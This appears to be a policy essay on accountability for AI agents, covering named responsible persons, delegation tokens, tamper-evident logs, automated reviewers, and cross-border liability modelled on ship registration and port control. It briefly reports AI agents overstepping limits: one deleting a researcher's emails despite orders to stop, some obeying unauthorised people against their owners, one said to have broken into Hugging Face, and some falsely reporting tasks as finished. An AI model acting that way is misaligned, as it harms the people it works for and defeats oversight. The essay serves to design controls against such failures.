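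The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision until later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but 17 of 29 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The participants were consumers who spent about eleven minutes on an imaginary day, so a trained manager might write better rules. But a manager who chose "ask" for every hard case would still face the same limit on how many actions one person can review.

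The reply holds when the limits keep the loss small even if nobody is watching. If the ordering system refuses any cancellation once the night's total reaches 50,000 euros, a mistaken agent cannot cause a loss of 4 million, even if the night manager is asleep. The ordering system has to enforce that limit because the agent may not follow an instruction. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting her emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

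The named person also has to know what permissions the agents actually have. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The specialists reported that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. A buyer with wide powers could therefore create an agent that exceeds the named person's limits without either of them noticing.

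The named person also needs authority over staffing. Each of the twenty agents produces three high-risk actions an hour. If a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can check twelve actions an hour, enough for four agents. The named person must be able to demand four more reviewers or switch off sixteen agents, because otherwise they cannot enforce the limit.

Software could do some of the checking. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. But those commands were obviously dangerous, whereas cancelling a good order looks just like cancelling a bad one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

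Permissions cannot prevent every error, because an agent can do the wrong thing with the powers it is meant to have. The retailer could measure this risk by adding a few false cancellation requests for made-up orders to each week's work and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they caught only one in five, the named person would have to lower the limit, run fewer agents or change how the requests look.

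The reply fails when someone other than the named person sets the limits. If the buying director decides how many agents run, how much they may cancel and who works at night, the night manager can't review the agents' actions or change the conditions that make review impossible. The retailer should then name the director instead.

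## Recording who answers for each agent across firms

Even if the retailer has named the right person for its purchasing agent and given them the staff, authority and switch they need, the supplier that lost 4 million euros still doesn't know who that person is. It knows only that software cancelled its orders overnight. To find someone who can stop the agent or explain what it did, the supplier needs a record that ties the agent to its named person and that nobody can secretly change after a loss.

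Few agents give other firms a verified way to tell whom they act for. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites data from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Of the agent sessions Arkose classified as legitimate, 97.7 per cent gave no verified indication of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose benefits from alarming figures, and this one depends on its own classification. Stojan also cites surveys collected by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 43 per cent of organisations relied on shared accounts for their agents and 68 per cent could not reliably tell an agent's activity from a human's in their logs. Vendors sponsored the surveys and used different methods, so the percentages are rough. But a firm whose agents all share one account will struggle to tell a supplier which agent cancelled an order.

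### Identifying the agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system (roughly one chat session) instead of only to the system as a whole. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. Two copies of the same purchasing agent can behave differently because their instructions differ or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

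An agent's ID consists of a unique identifier and attributes such as the deployer's name, past incidents and the agents that created it. In a hypothetical example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID links back to the original agent, so police who start from one call can find the user behind all of them. A user could sometimes avoid such a link by manually copying text from one session into a new one.

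An attacker could also alter an ID in transit, issue a fake one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption protects an ID in transit, and a digital signature lets the recipient detect a fake. To prevent someone from reusing a genuine ID, the system has to bind it to each message the agent sends. If the logistics firm's agent only typed a name into its messages, the retailer would have none of these protections.

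### Who authorised what, and until when

An identifier does not show that anybody gave the agent permission to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose recording that permission with three digital tokens. A user token identifies the human, an agent token identifies the agent, and a delegation token, which the human signs, authorises that agent to act for that human. The delegation token refers to the other two, so nobody can attach the permission to another agent. It should also contain an expiry time or an address where others can check whether the human has withdrawn it. The company that already confirms the user's logins, such as Google, would confirm the tokens to outside services.

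For the retailer, a delegation might read, "Until 06:00 tomorrow, purchasing agent 7F2 may place orders, and may cancel orders worth up to 50,000 euros in total." Under the scheme in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the night manager would read a text like this, on a phone if they wished, and sign it with a passkey, a login that a fingerprint or PIN unlocks. Software can't reliably enforce plain language, so South and colleagues would have an AI translate it into exact rules for the human to approve, though they accept that people will miss some translation errors.

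*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which binds an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, a temporary permission to act. A similar distinction suits a retailer whose managers change during the night, because the retailer remains the deployer while each handover replaces the delegation. When the night manager accepts the role at 17:55, a single entry in the retailer's register should end the buyer's delegation and begin the manager's, so that exactly one person is named at all times.

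### Passing authority to sub-agents

The link to a human is easy to lose when one agent starts another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the main agent summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which then uses a login that identifies the software but not the user. The service that receives the request can confirm that the login is genuine but cannot identify who wanted the action.

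Under *AIP* (2026), a proposed Agent Identity Protocol, a sub-agent can never receive more authority than its parent holds. The original delegation limits the length of the chain, to three links by default. Every link must include a reason, and a short-lived sub-agent's authority typically expires within minutes. Narrowing authority matters because, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains, existing standards can record a chain of delegations without reducing what each agent may do. Some permissions, such as reading confidential documents and sending email, are also harmless separately but dangerous together.

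*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that AIP sets a monetary limit for each token but does not keep a running total. If the purchasing agent gave ten sub-agents a token for 50,000 euros each, together they could cancel orders worth 500,000 euros without any of them exceeding its limit. The ordering system therefore has to keep one total for the agent and everything it starts.

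### Withdrawing authority

If the retailer dismisses the night manager, or somebody steals the manager's phone, the retailer has to cancel everything the manager signed. *xChk* (2026) describes a design in which revoking the human at the top of a chain invalidates every agent below, and work can resume only under another verified human. This fits the rule that a running agent always needs one named person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a different design, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent line of authority remains valid. That is convenient for two departments that share an agent, but a forgotten authorisation from the buying director could keep it running after the night manager had withdrawn theirs.

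Withdrawal takes time to reach everybody, a problem reflected in the title of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026). The retailer's system may have recorded the withdrawal while the logistics firm still accepts the old token. *AGENTCAP* (2026) deals with this by rechecking every link each time instead of relying on stored results, but no agent can act if the server that answers these checks fails. Short expiry times are a useful backup, since a token that lasts ten minutes can be used for at most ten minutes after withdrawal, even if the notice never arrives.

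### Keeping a log that reveals changes

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone alters entry 12, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 13. A retailer that controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so it should send the latest one to an outsider, perhaps its insurer, every hour. Checking the log against the outsider's copy reveals later changes, but not whether an entry was true when it was written.

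The agent should not write its own log. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers worked with a group of agents and tried to mislead them. Each agent had a designated owner, but some followed instructions from people with no authority over them, even against the owner's interests. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably behave as if they are accountable to their owner. An agent cannot verify an owner's name written in its instructions, and an outsider can imitate it.

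The researchers were looking for failures and gave the agents very wide access, so the exercise does not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The agents also resisted some of the attempts. But even a few failures show that telling an agent who is in charge does not put that person in control. The log and the checks on the agent's authority belong in software that the agent cannot change.

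### A check before each consequential action

An action is consequential if the agent cannot easily undo it or if it could cost somebody money. Before carrying out such an action, the retailer's ordering system could go through these steps:

1. Look up the agent's identifier in the retailer's register. For a sub-agent, also look up the agent that started it, and continue to the top of the chain.
2. Confirm that exactly one person holds the role of named person and has accepted it.
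3. Check the signature on every link between that person and the agent, and confirm that no link has expired and nobody has withdrawn one.
4. Confirm that every link permits the action, and reserve its value against the night's total.
5. If the delegation requires human approval for this action, wait for the answer.
6. Log the action, the named person and the results of the checks, then issue a permission that works once, for this action only.

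If a check in steps 1 to 4 fails or gets no answer, or if it cannot write to the log, the system refuses the action, puts the agent into its safe state and alerts the named person. If nobody holds the role, the system alerts the deputy.

The reservation in step 4 comes from *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a similar set of checks for transactions. Suppose the agent has already cancelled orders worth 40,000 euros, and two sub-agents each ask to cancel an order worth 8,000 at the same time. Without a reservation, both checks would show 10,000 euros left and both requests would pass, bringing the total to 56,000.

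These checks will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. If the night manager's delegation expires at six and the morning buyer is late, ordering stops until somebody accepts the role. The retailer could extend the delegation by an hour, but the night manager would have to agree to stay responsible for that hour.

### The purchasing-agent case

In the original case, the purchasing agent could cancel any order without approval. If the night manager had signed a delegation with the same powers, all the cancellations would have passed every check, and the procedure would have clearly recorded who was responsible for the loss. This is because the procedure tests only whether the agent has authority, not whether it is using that authority sensibly.

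The nightly limit of 50,000 euros greatly reduces the supplier's loss. Suppose the original loss of 4 million euros came from 300 equal orders, each worth about 13,300 euros. The agent cancels three orders, then enters its safe state because a fourth cancellation would exceed the limit. The supplier loses about 40,000 euros.

An investigator needs records from every firm to explain even this smaller loss. Srinivasan would require a log at each handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The table extends this log to every boundary between firms and adds the named person.

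| Boundary | What the record should contain | What the supplier may never learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to integrator | The model's version and the date of any change | Whether a change to the model caused the mistake |
| Integrator to retailer | The version of the agent's instructions and who approved it | Why the agent treated a full sailing as a failed delivery |
| Logistics firm's agent to purchasing agent | The signed report of a full sailing and the logistics firm's named person | Who answers for the report |
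| Purchasing agent to logistics firm's agent | The request to release the bookings and the delegation behind it | Whether the retailer had authorised the release |
| Retailer to supplier | The cancellation, the agent's identifier and a way to reach the night manager | Whom to call |

If the Singapore logistics firm does not take part, the supplier can still trace the cancellation to the night manager, and the retailer can still prove that a report that the sailing was full arrived at 01:10. But nobody outside the logistics firm can tell who was in charge of its agent or why the agent sent the report. The supplier might have to sue in Singapore just to find out.

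The retailer can limit the damage by refusing to cancel anything because of an unsigned report. Its agent could still show the report to the night manager, who could phone the logistics firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme that registers each agent to an identified legal person and also has the other affected firms check an action before the agent takes it. Under that scheme, the logistics firm would have asked for proof that the purchasing agent could release the bookings. This would give the supplier a second safeguard, but large firms can impose such a condition on their partners much more easily than small ones can.

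A firm that receives requests from agents may also want a say in which ones it deals with. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) uses a single number to limit how many times an agent's authority can be passed on, with zero forbidding it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) objects that this framework gives no separate say to the firm whose data the agents use, because the humans and agents who hold the permission control the chain of delegation. The logistics firm might trust the retailer's purchasing agent but not a stranger's sub-agent with a valid token, and it should be able to refuse the sub-agent.

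### What standards exist

*AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no standard ready for general use that lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to a human. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar, assumes that a human is there to consent and that authority passes only once. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to check the whole chain, but it is only a proposal.

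Other proposals cover parts of the problem as Internet-Drafts, working documents that sometimes become internet standards. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes one that records the human origin of a delegation. Others cover withdrawing tokens everywhere at once and carrying the user's and agent's identities through a series of requests. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so these proposals show interest in the problem but not agreement on a solution.

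The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is working on the same questions. In February 2026, it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked how firms should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and is planning a project to demonstrate possible answers. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October it published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

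Payment protocols have gone further. Google's protocol for purchases by agents ties a signed mandate to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's lets merchants authenticate an agent. The retailer would need something similar for cancellations, which can cost a supplier as much as a fraudulent purchase costs a customer.

### Forged names and empty ones

A thief who copies the night manager's key can sign delegations that look genuine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that an agent cannot transfer and that cloud platforms tie to the place where the agent runs, so that a stolen credential is useless elsewhere. Chan and colleagues worry about false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. They think an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. The record gives the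 supplier someone to ask, but the night manager must be free to prove that someone else signed.

A real person's name can also be useless, for example if the retailer registers an intern or makes one employee the named person for 10,000 agents. *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) calls responsibility "nominal" when the party that bears it has nothing to lose. It defines a responsibility anchor as a position where a sanction can take effect and cause its bearer a real loss. An anchor has four requirements: the sanctioned party must be the one that acted, it must have a stake, and the sanction must be enforceable and impossible to avoid. The intern could lose a job, but that does not help if the intern cannot control the agent.

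*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) uses the same term for a human or an organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk of a software change. It compares the written rules with people's technical permissions and with what they do in practice. If these conflict, the change has no valid anchor and cannot proceed. The retailer's register could apply part of this test automatically by rejecting any named person whose account cannot stop the agent. It could also limit how many agents one person may answer for. A register cannot detect that an intern is too frightened of the buying director to use the stop button, so somebody still has to test that in practice.

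### Who can see the name

If every cancellation carried the night manager's name, angry suppliers could find them at home. South and colleagues warn of a less obvious risk, that a company that confirms tokens for many services could see which services each agent uses and build a detailed profile of its user. Chan and colleagues compare recording an agent's ID to using cookies to track people across websites.

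The supplier needs to be able to reach the named person but usually does not need to know who they are. The cancellation could include a reference number and a telephone number that always reaches whoever holds the role. The register would keep the real name and release it to a regulator, a court or someone who can show a plausible loss. The register would still attract thieves and governments that want to identify users. Separate registers would expose fewer people at once than a single worldwide list, but a deployer that runs its own register has an obvious reason to alter it after an accident. If the deployer sent the register's fingerprints to an outsider, as with the log, they would reveal any such change.

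### Agents with no known owner

Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and run an agent without a deployer assigning it an ID. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest the law could treat such an agent as a defendant, much like an arrested ship, so that a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. Seizing funds held by a bank or payment company could compensate a victim, but copies of the software could keep running.

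To deal with copying, he ties an agent's identity to a registry entry and to one authorised running unit, not to the model itself. A copy without an entry would have no licence or account of its own. An agent needs both to act, so a regulator can sanction it by taking them away, whether or not the agent feels the loss. He sums this up as "give the machine a corpus, not a personhood". The scheme works only if banks, shops and other services refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

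Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs use services but with restrictions, such as limits on how often they can make financial transactions. That seems sensible, since a student's home-made agent should be able to read the supplier's catalogue but not cancel 300 orders. To help people who run their own agents, they suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. But an automatic certificate may show only that someone controls a key, so a registry for agents that move large sums would also have to check the applicant's identity, as a bank does.

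Ordinary firms can also end up with ownerless agents when an employee leaves and an agent keeps running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that organisations decide whether an agent's credentials should expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation when the agent outlives the session that authorised it. Expiry is the safest default, because a forgotten purchasing agent would lose its power to place or cancel orders on the first morning nobody renewed its delegation.

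None of this stops a criminal who runs an agent on their own computers and uses stolen accounts. The victim might trace the attack to the account's owner, who is also a victim.

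## Owners, agents and courts in different countries

A register that names the retailer's night manager is of little use to the supplier if no court or regulator can reach that manager or the retailer. Suppose the supplier is a clothing factory in Vietnam, and the firms that contributed to its loss are in Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States, with no offices or bank accounts in Vietnam. Disputes like this are routine in shipping. States have built up several layers of rules to make sure that somebody answers for the loss, but owners have found ways around most of them.

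### How a ship gets a nationality

When Guinea arrested the tanker *Saiga* off West Africa in October 1997, a company in Cyprus owned it, a firm in Glasgow managed it and a firm in Geneva had chartered it. Its crew was Ukrainian, and it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, so at least that country's government had a clear duty to supervise it.

That duty comes from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 91 lets each state decide which ships may register with it and fly its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag, and on the high seas normally only that flag state has jurisdiction over it. Article 94 obliges the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship. Leite Neves da Luz notes that this jurisdiction extends to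 the master, officers and crew, whatever their nationality.

The Convention does not define a genuine link. Guinea argued that Saint Vincent had none with the *Saiga* because Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, explains that the tribunal saw the link as a way to make flag states do their duty, not to let other states challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report the facts to the flag state. The tribunal treated this as the only remedy, though it is a weak one if the flag state is not interested.

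### What a port can do

Ports provide a stronger check. The flag state, or an organisation it authorises, surveys a ship and issues certificates for its structure, safety equipment and safety management. SOLAS requires other countries to accept these certificates unless an inspector has clear grounds to believe the ship does not match them. In that case the port can detain the ship until the fault is fixed.

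Detaining a ship works across borders because the inspector does not have to find the owner. A company that ignores letters will usually respond when its ship cannot leave Rotterdam. Ports can enforce compulsory insurance in the same way.

If only one port were strict, bad ships would go to its neighbours, so maritime authorities share their inspection results through regional agreements. The Paris MoU, which covers Europe and Canada, reports 16,474 inspections in 2025 and 688 detentions, or 4.18 per cent, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also banned 19 ships from its members' ports. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports 35,546 inspections, a record for the region, and 1,255 detentions, or 3.53 per cent. Inspectors there boarded about two-thirds of the individual ships that called at the region's ports.

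The Paris MoU also puts flags on a white, grey or black list, based on three years of detentions. These are some of its results for 2023 to 2025:

| Flag | List | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Greece | White | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
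| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so these rates do not describe whole fleets. But the gap between Panama and Cameroon is too wide for this selection to explain much of it.

### Flags, shell companies and distant managers

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept ships with foreign owners. On 1 January 2026 their registers held about 45 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Greek companies owned more capacity than those of any other country, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts the open registries' share at more than 70 per cent, presumably because the two counts include different flags.

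An open registry can be strict. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a small state can supervise a large fleet through offices in major ports, reputable surveyors and the threat of striking a ship off the register. The Marshall Islands' record supports him more clearly than Panama's does. He worries more about what the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List calls "flags of deceit", states that knowingly shelter the "shadow fleet" of old tankers carrying sanctioned oil. The insurer Allianz estimates that this fleet has about 600 tankers, or about 17 per cent of the world's total. He thinks other countries may refuse to recognise such a flag, because a state that will not control its ships should not be able to stop others from doing so. He acknowledges that the *Saiga* judgment makes this argument difficult.

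Port inspections miss many of these tankers because they sail past a coast without calling at a port. Others fly the flag of a country that never registered them. In April 2026 the IMO's Legal Committee discussed more than 500 falsely flagged ships, according to LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry from an office in Virginia. The committee also heard of a ship that sank and whose insurance claimants could not enforce, and it expressed concern that some registries lack the capacity to check insurers. It approved voluntary guidelines on verifying owners, ships and insurance, which the IMO describes as the first international framework for ship registration (PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines*).

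Owners can also protect themselves with one-ship companies. If a group puts each of its ten ships in a separate company, someone with a claim against one ship usually cannot arrest the other nine. English courts accept this as a way to limit future liabilities, though they may disregard a sham transfer meant to escape an existing claim. South Africa lets a claimant arrest an "associated ship" that the same people control through another company, but few other countries have adopted this rule.

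In February 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted 823 tankers whose registered owners were companies in the Marshall Islands or Liberia but whose declared beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from the ships, were in Greece. The Marshall Islands keeps everything about such a company confidential except its registration date.

A manager in a third country adds another barrier, as prosecutors in the *Dali* case have found. Port authorities have started to track companies as well as flags. Since January 2026 the Tokyo MOU has published quarterly lists of the best- and worst-performing companies, which makes it harder for a company to escape a bad record by changing a ship's flag.

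### When the master works in another country

Remote operations centres could make this worse. Suppose the master of a Liberian-flagged ship works at a centre in Poland, and Liberia suspects that the master sleeps on duty. Liberian inspectors could board the ship, but they could not enter the centre without Polish consent.

The IMO's Legal Committee discussed this problem in 2024. According to the IMO, there was support for certifying centres on the model of the ISM Code, and nobody identified a specific legal obstacle. Some delegations still doubted that a flag state could meet its duties under Articles 91 and 94 if the centre was abroad. The committee expected the flag state and the host state to make arrangements once real cases arose.

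At the joint working group that May, one delegation objected that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory, so somebody has to define how far the flag state's jurisdiction reaches. Another warned that complicated jurisdictional arrangements had already harmed seafarers. The group decided it did not need to pursue these concerns.

The IMO's MASS Code has since adopted the certification model. A centre should hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by the ship's flag state or an organisation that state recognises. A centre that runs twelve ships under four flags would therefore deal with four authorities. A company that specialises in running centres can also have its own safety management system certified, much as an ISM company does. The certificates lapse when a ship changes flag.

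Withdrawal is less well coordinated. If Liberia withdraws the Polish centre's certificate for one ship, then under the Code it should review the other certificates it has issued to that centre. This provision does not cover certificates from the other three flag states, which might still rely on a centre that Liberia no longer trusts.

Certification gives the flag state a way to stop the ship, but no power to search the centre or question its staff. Leite Neves da Luz argues that Article 94 requires effective control, whether or not the master is on the bridge. If he is right, a master may in principle lawfully work from abroad, but a flag state would be wise to get the host state's agreement to inspections before issuing a certificate. The question remains open, and in April 2026 the Legal Committee rejected as premature a proposal for a working group on autonomous ships at its next session.

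### Ports for AI agents

No state registers running AI agents as it registers ships. The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems is meant to list systems, not each running copy. A deployer can move an agent to another country, perhaps within minutes, by copying it to a server there and deleting the original, so the server's location is a poor basis for the agent's nationality. The deployer's home country is a better basis, but a deployer can be a shell company with one agent and no assets, the software equivalent of a one-ship company.

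To do business, the purchasing agent still needs a cloud host, a payment network and its suppliers' ordering systems. Any of these providers could refuse an agent that lacks insurance or a named person, and suspend one whose deployer ignored a serious fault. As with a detained ship, they could act without first finding the deployer, who would have to contact them to restore the agent's access.

A single strict platform would have the same problem as a single strict port, because the deployer could take its agent to a competitor. Platforms would need to share their suspensions. They would also need to record them against the deployer and the people who control it, because a ban on one agent's identifier would achieve little if the deployer could start a copy under a new one.

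Private platforms are also less trustworthy than port inspectors, who are public officials applying treaty rules. A marketplace that sells its own purchasing agent has a reason to find fault with a rival's. Legislators should therefore set the conditions of entry, require platforms to give reasons for a refusal, and provide a quick way to appeal.

Requiring insurance also takes bargaining power. A deployer would hardly give up the European or American market to avoid the premium, but it might well give up a small market. The Vietnamese factory could set its ordering system to reject uninsured agents, but it would then risk losing its largest customer.

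Some agents will never ask a platform for admission, just as a shadow tanker does not call at Rotterdam. One example is the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face.

### The EU's authorised representatives

The European Union already requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative it can reach. Under the AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Lawmakers postponed a similar rule for high-risk systems to December 2027.

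The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps them available for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. Regulators may deal with the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the authorities why. The developer then needs a new representative to sell in the EU.

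EU laws differ on whether a foreign company's representative has to pay victims. The AI Act does not require it. Under the rules on medical devices, if a foreign manufacturer has neglected its duties, its representative is jointly liable for a defective device. European data protection law also requires many foreign companies to have a representative. In 2021 an English judge rejected a man's claim against a US company's representative in Britain over the company's profile of him. She held that a representative does not take on the foreign company's liability.

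These rules would do little for the clothing factory. The US developer's representative would answer regulators' questions about the model, not a supplier's questions about cancelled orders. The retailer and the integrator are in the EU, so they need no representative there. The Singapore logistics firm may be the hardest of the four to reach from Europe, but the AI Act does not require it to appoint a representative because it only uses an agent.

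### Where the supplier could sue

A Vietnamese court might accept the case because the loss occurred in Vietnam, but there would be nothing there to seize. Unless a treaty applied, a German court would enforce the Vietnamese judgment only on certain conditions, including that Vietnam would do the same for a German judgment. The supplier would do better to start in Germany, where the retailer has shops, stock and bank accounts. EU rules would let the supplier add the Dutch integrator to the same case if the claims were closely connected, and enforce the judgment in the Netherlands without a separate recognition procedure.

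A claim against the logistics firm is more difficult. A German court can hear a money claim against a foreign company that has assets in Germany, provided the dispute has enough connection with the country. The firm's only German asset may be the freight charges that the retailer still owes it. If these come to 200,000 euros, the court could order the retailer to pay that sum to the supplier instead of the firm.

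If the firm's share of the loss is 35 per cent, or 1.4 million euros, the supplier would have to try to recover the other 1.2 million in Singapore. Courts there generally enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country, took part in the case or had agreed to the jurisdiction of its courts. The firm might therefore do best to ignore the German case.

A claimant could not necessarily pursue the parent company through its German subsidiary. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a Texas judgment for workers exposed to asbestos. Cape's subsidiaries had marketed the asbestos in America, but the court found that Cape itself had not been present there.

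The supplier could sue the developer in the United States, but that would be expensive. It might need only the developer's records, and US law lets a party to a foreign case ask an American court to order a company there to hand over documents.

If the supplier's contract with the retailer provides for arbitration, an award will usually be easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment, because more than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention on enforcing arbitration awards. But arbitration binds only those who agreed to it, which probably leaves out the other three firms.

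EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred to a tort claim, so a German court might have to decide the supplier's claim under Vietnamese law. A German statute making deployers strictly liable for their agents might therefore not help the supplier unless legislators had expressly extended it to losses abroad.

The Civil Liability Convention, which covers oil tankers, avoids most of these difficulties. Victims sue in the country where the pollution damage occurred, and the other member states must recognise the judgment, with narrow exceptions such as fraud. A similar treaty for agents would let the factory sue in Vietnam and collect in Singapore. Until states agree on one, an insurer could promise in its certificate to accept claims in the victim's own courts and pay what they award, and a platform could make that promise a condition of entry.

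### Representatives in name only

If large markets required every foreign deployer to have a local representative, somebody would soon offer the service for, say, 600 euros a year and sign up 400 clients without knowing anything about their agents. The business would resemble a ship registry that rents out its flag. Such a representative would still be better than none, because the supplier's lawyers could deliver their papers. But platforms might treat the name on the certificate as evidence that somebody had checked the agent.

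Making representatives liable for unpaid claims would raise their fees. If each client had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 1 million euros and not paying, the expected cost would be 5,000 euros per client a year. A representative charging 600 euros could not cover that, and would have to charge more or turn risky clients away. Small, careful foreign firms would also pay more unless the representative could tell them from risky ones. A representative with no assets could keep its fee at 600 euros and close after the first large claim, so liability would have to come with insurance or a deposit.

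Publishing representatives' results would also help. The Paris MoU rates the organisations that survey ships on behalf of flag states, and in 2025 it placed three of the 32 in its low category. A regulator could publish similar figures for each representative, such as the number of its clients' agents that platforms had suspended and how quickly it answered a test call.

The certificate should identify both the representative and the named person. A lawyer in Frankfurt can accept a claim against the logistics firm, but the firm needs its night manager in Singapore to judge at two in the morning whether its agent should release 300 bookings. Platforms should suspend the agent if the night manager does not answer a regulator's test call.
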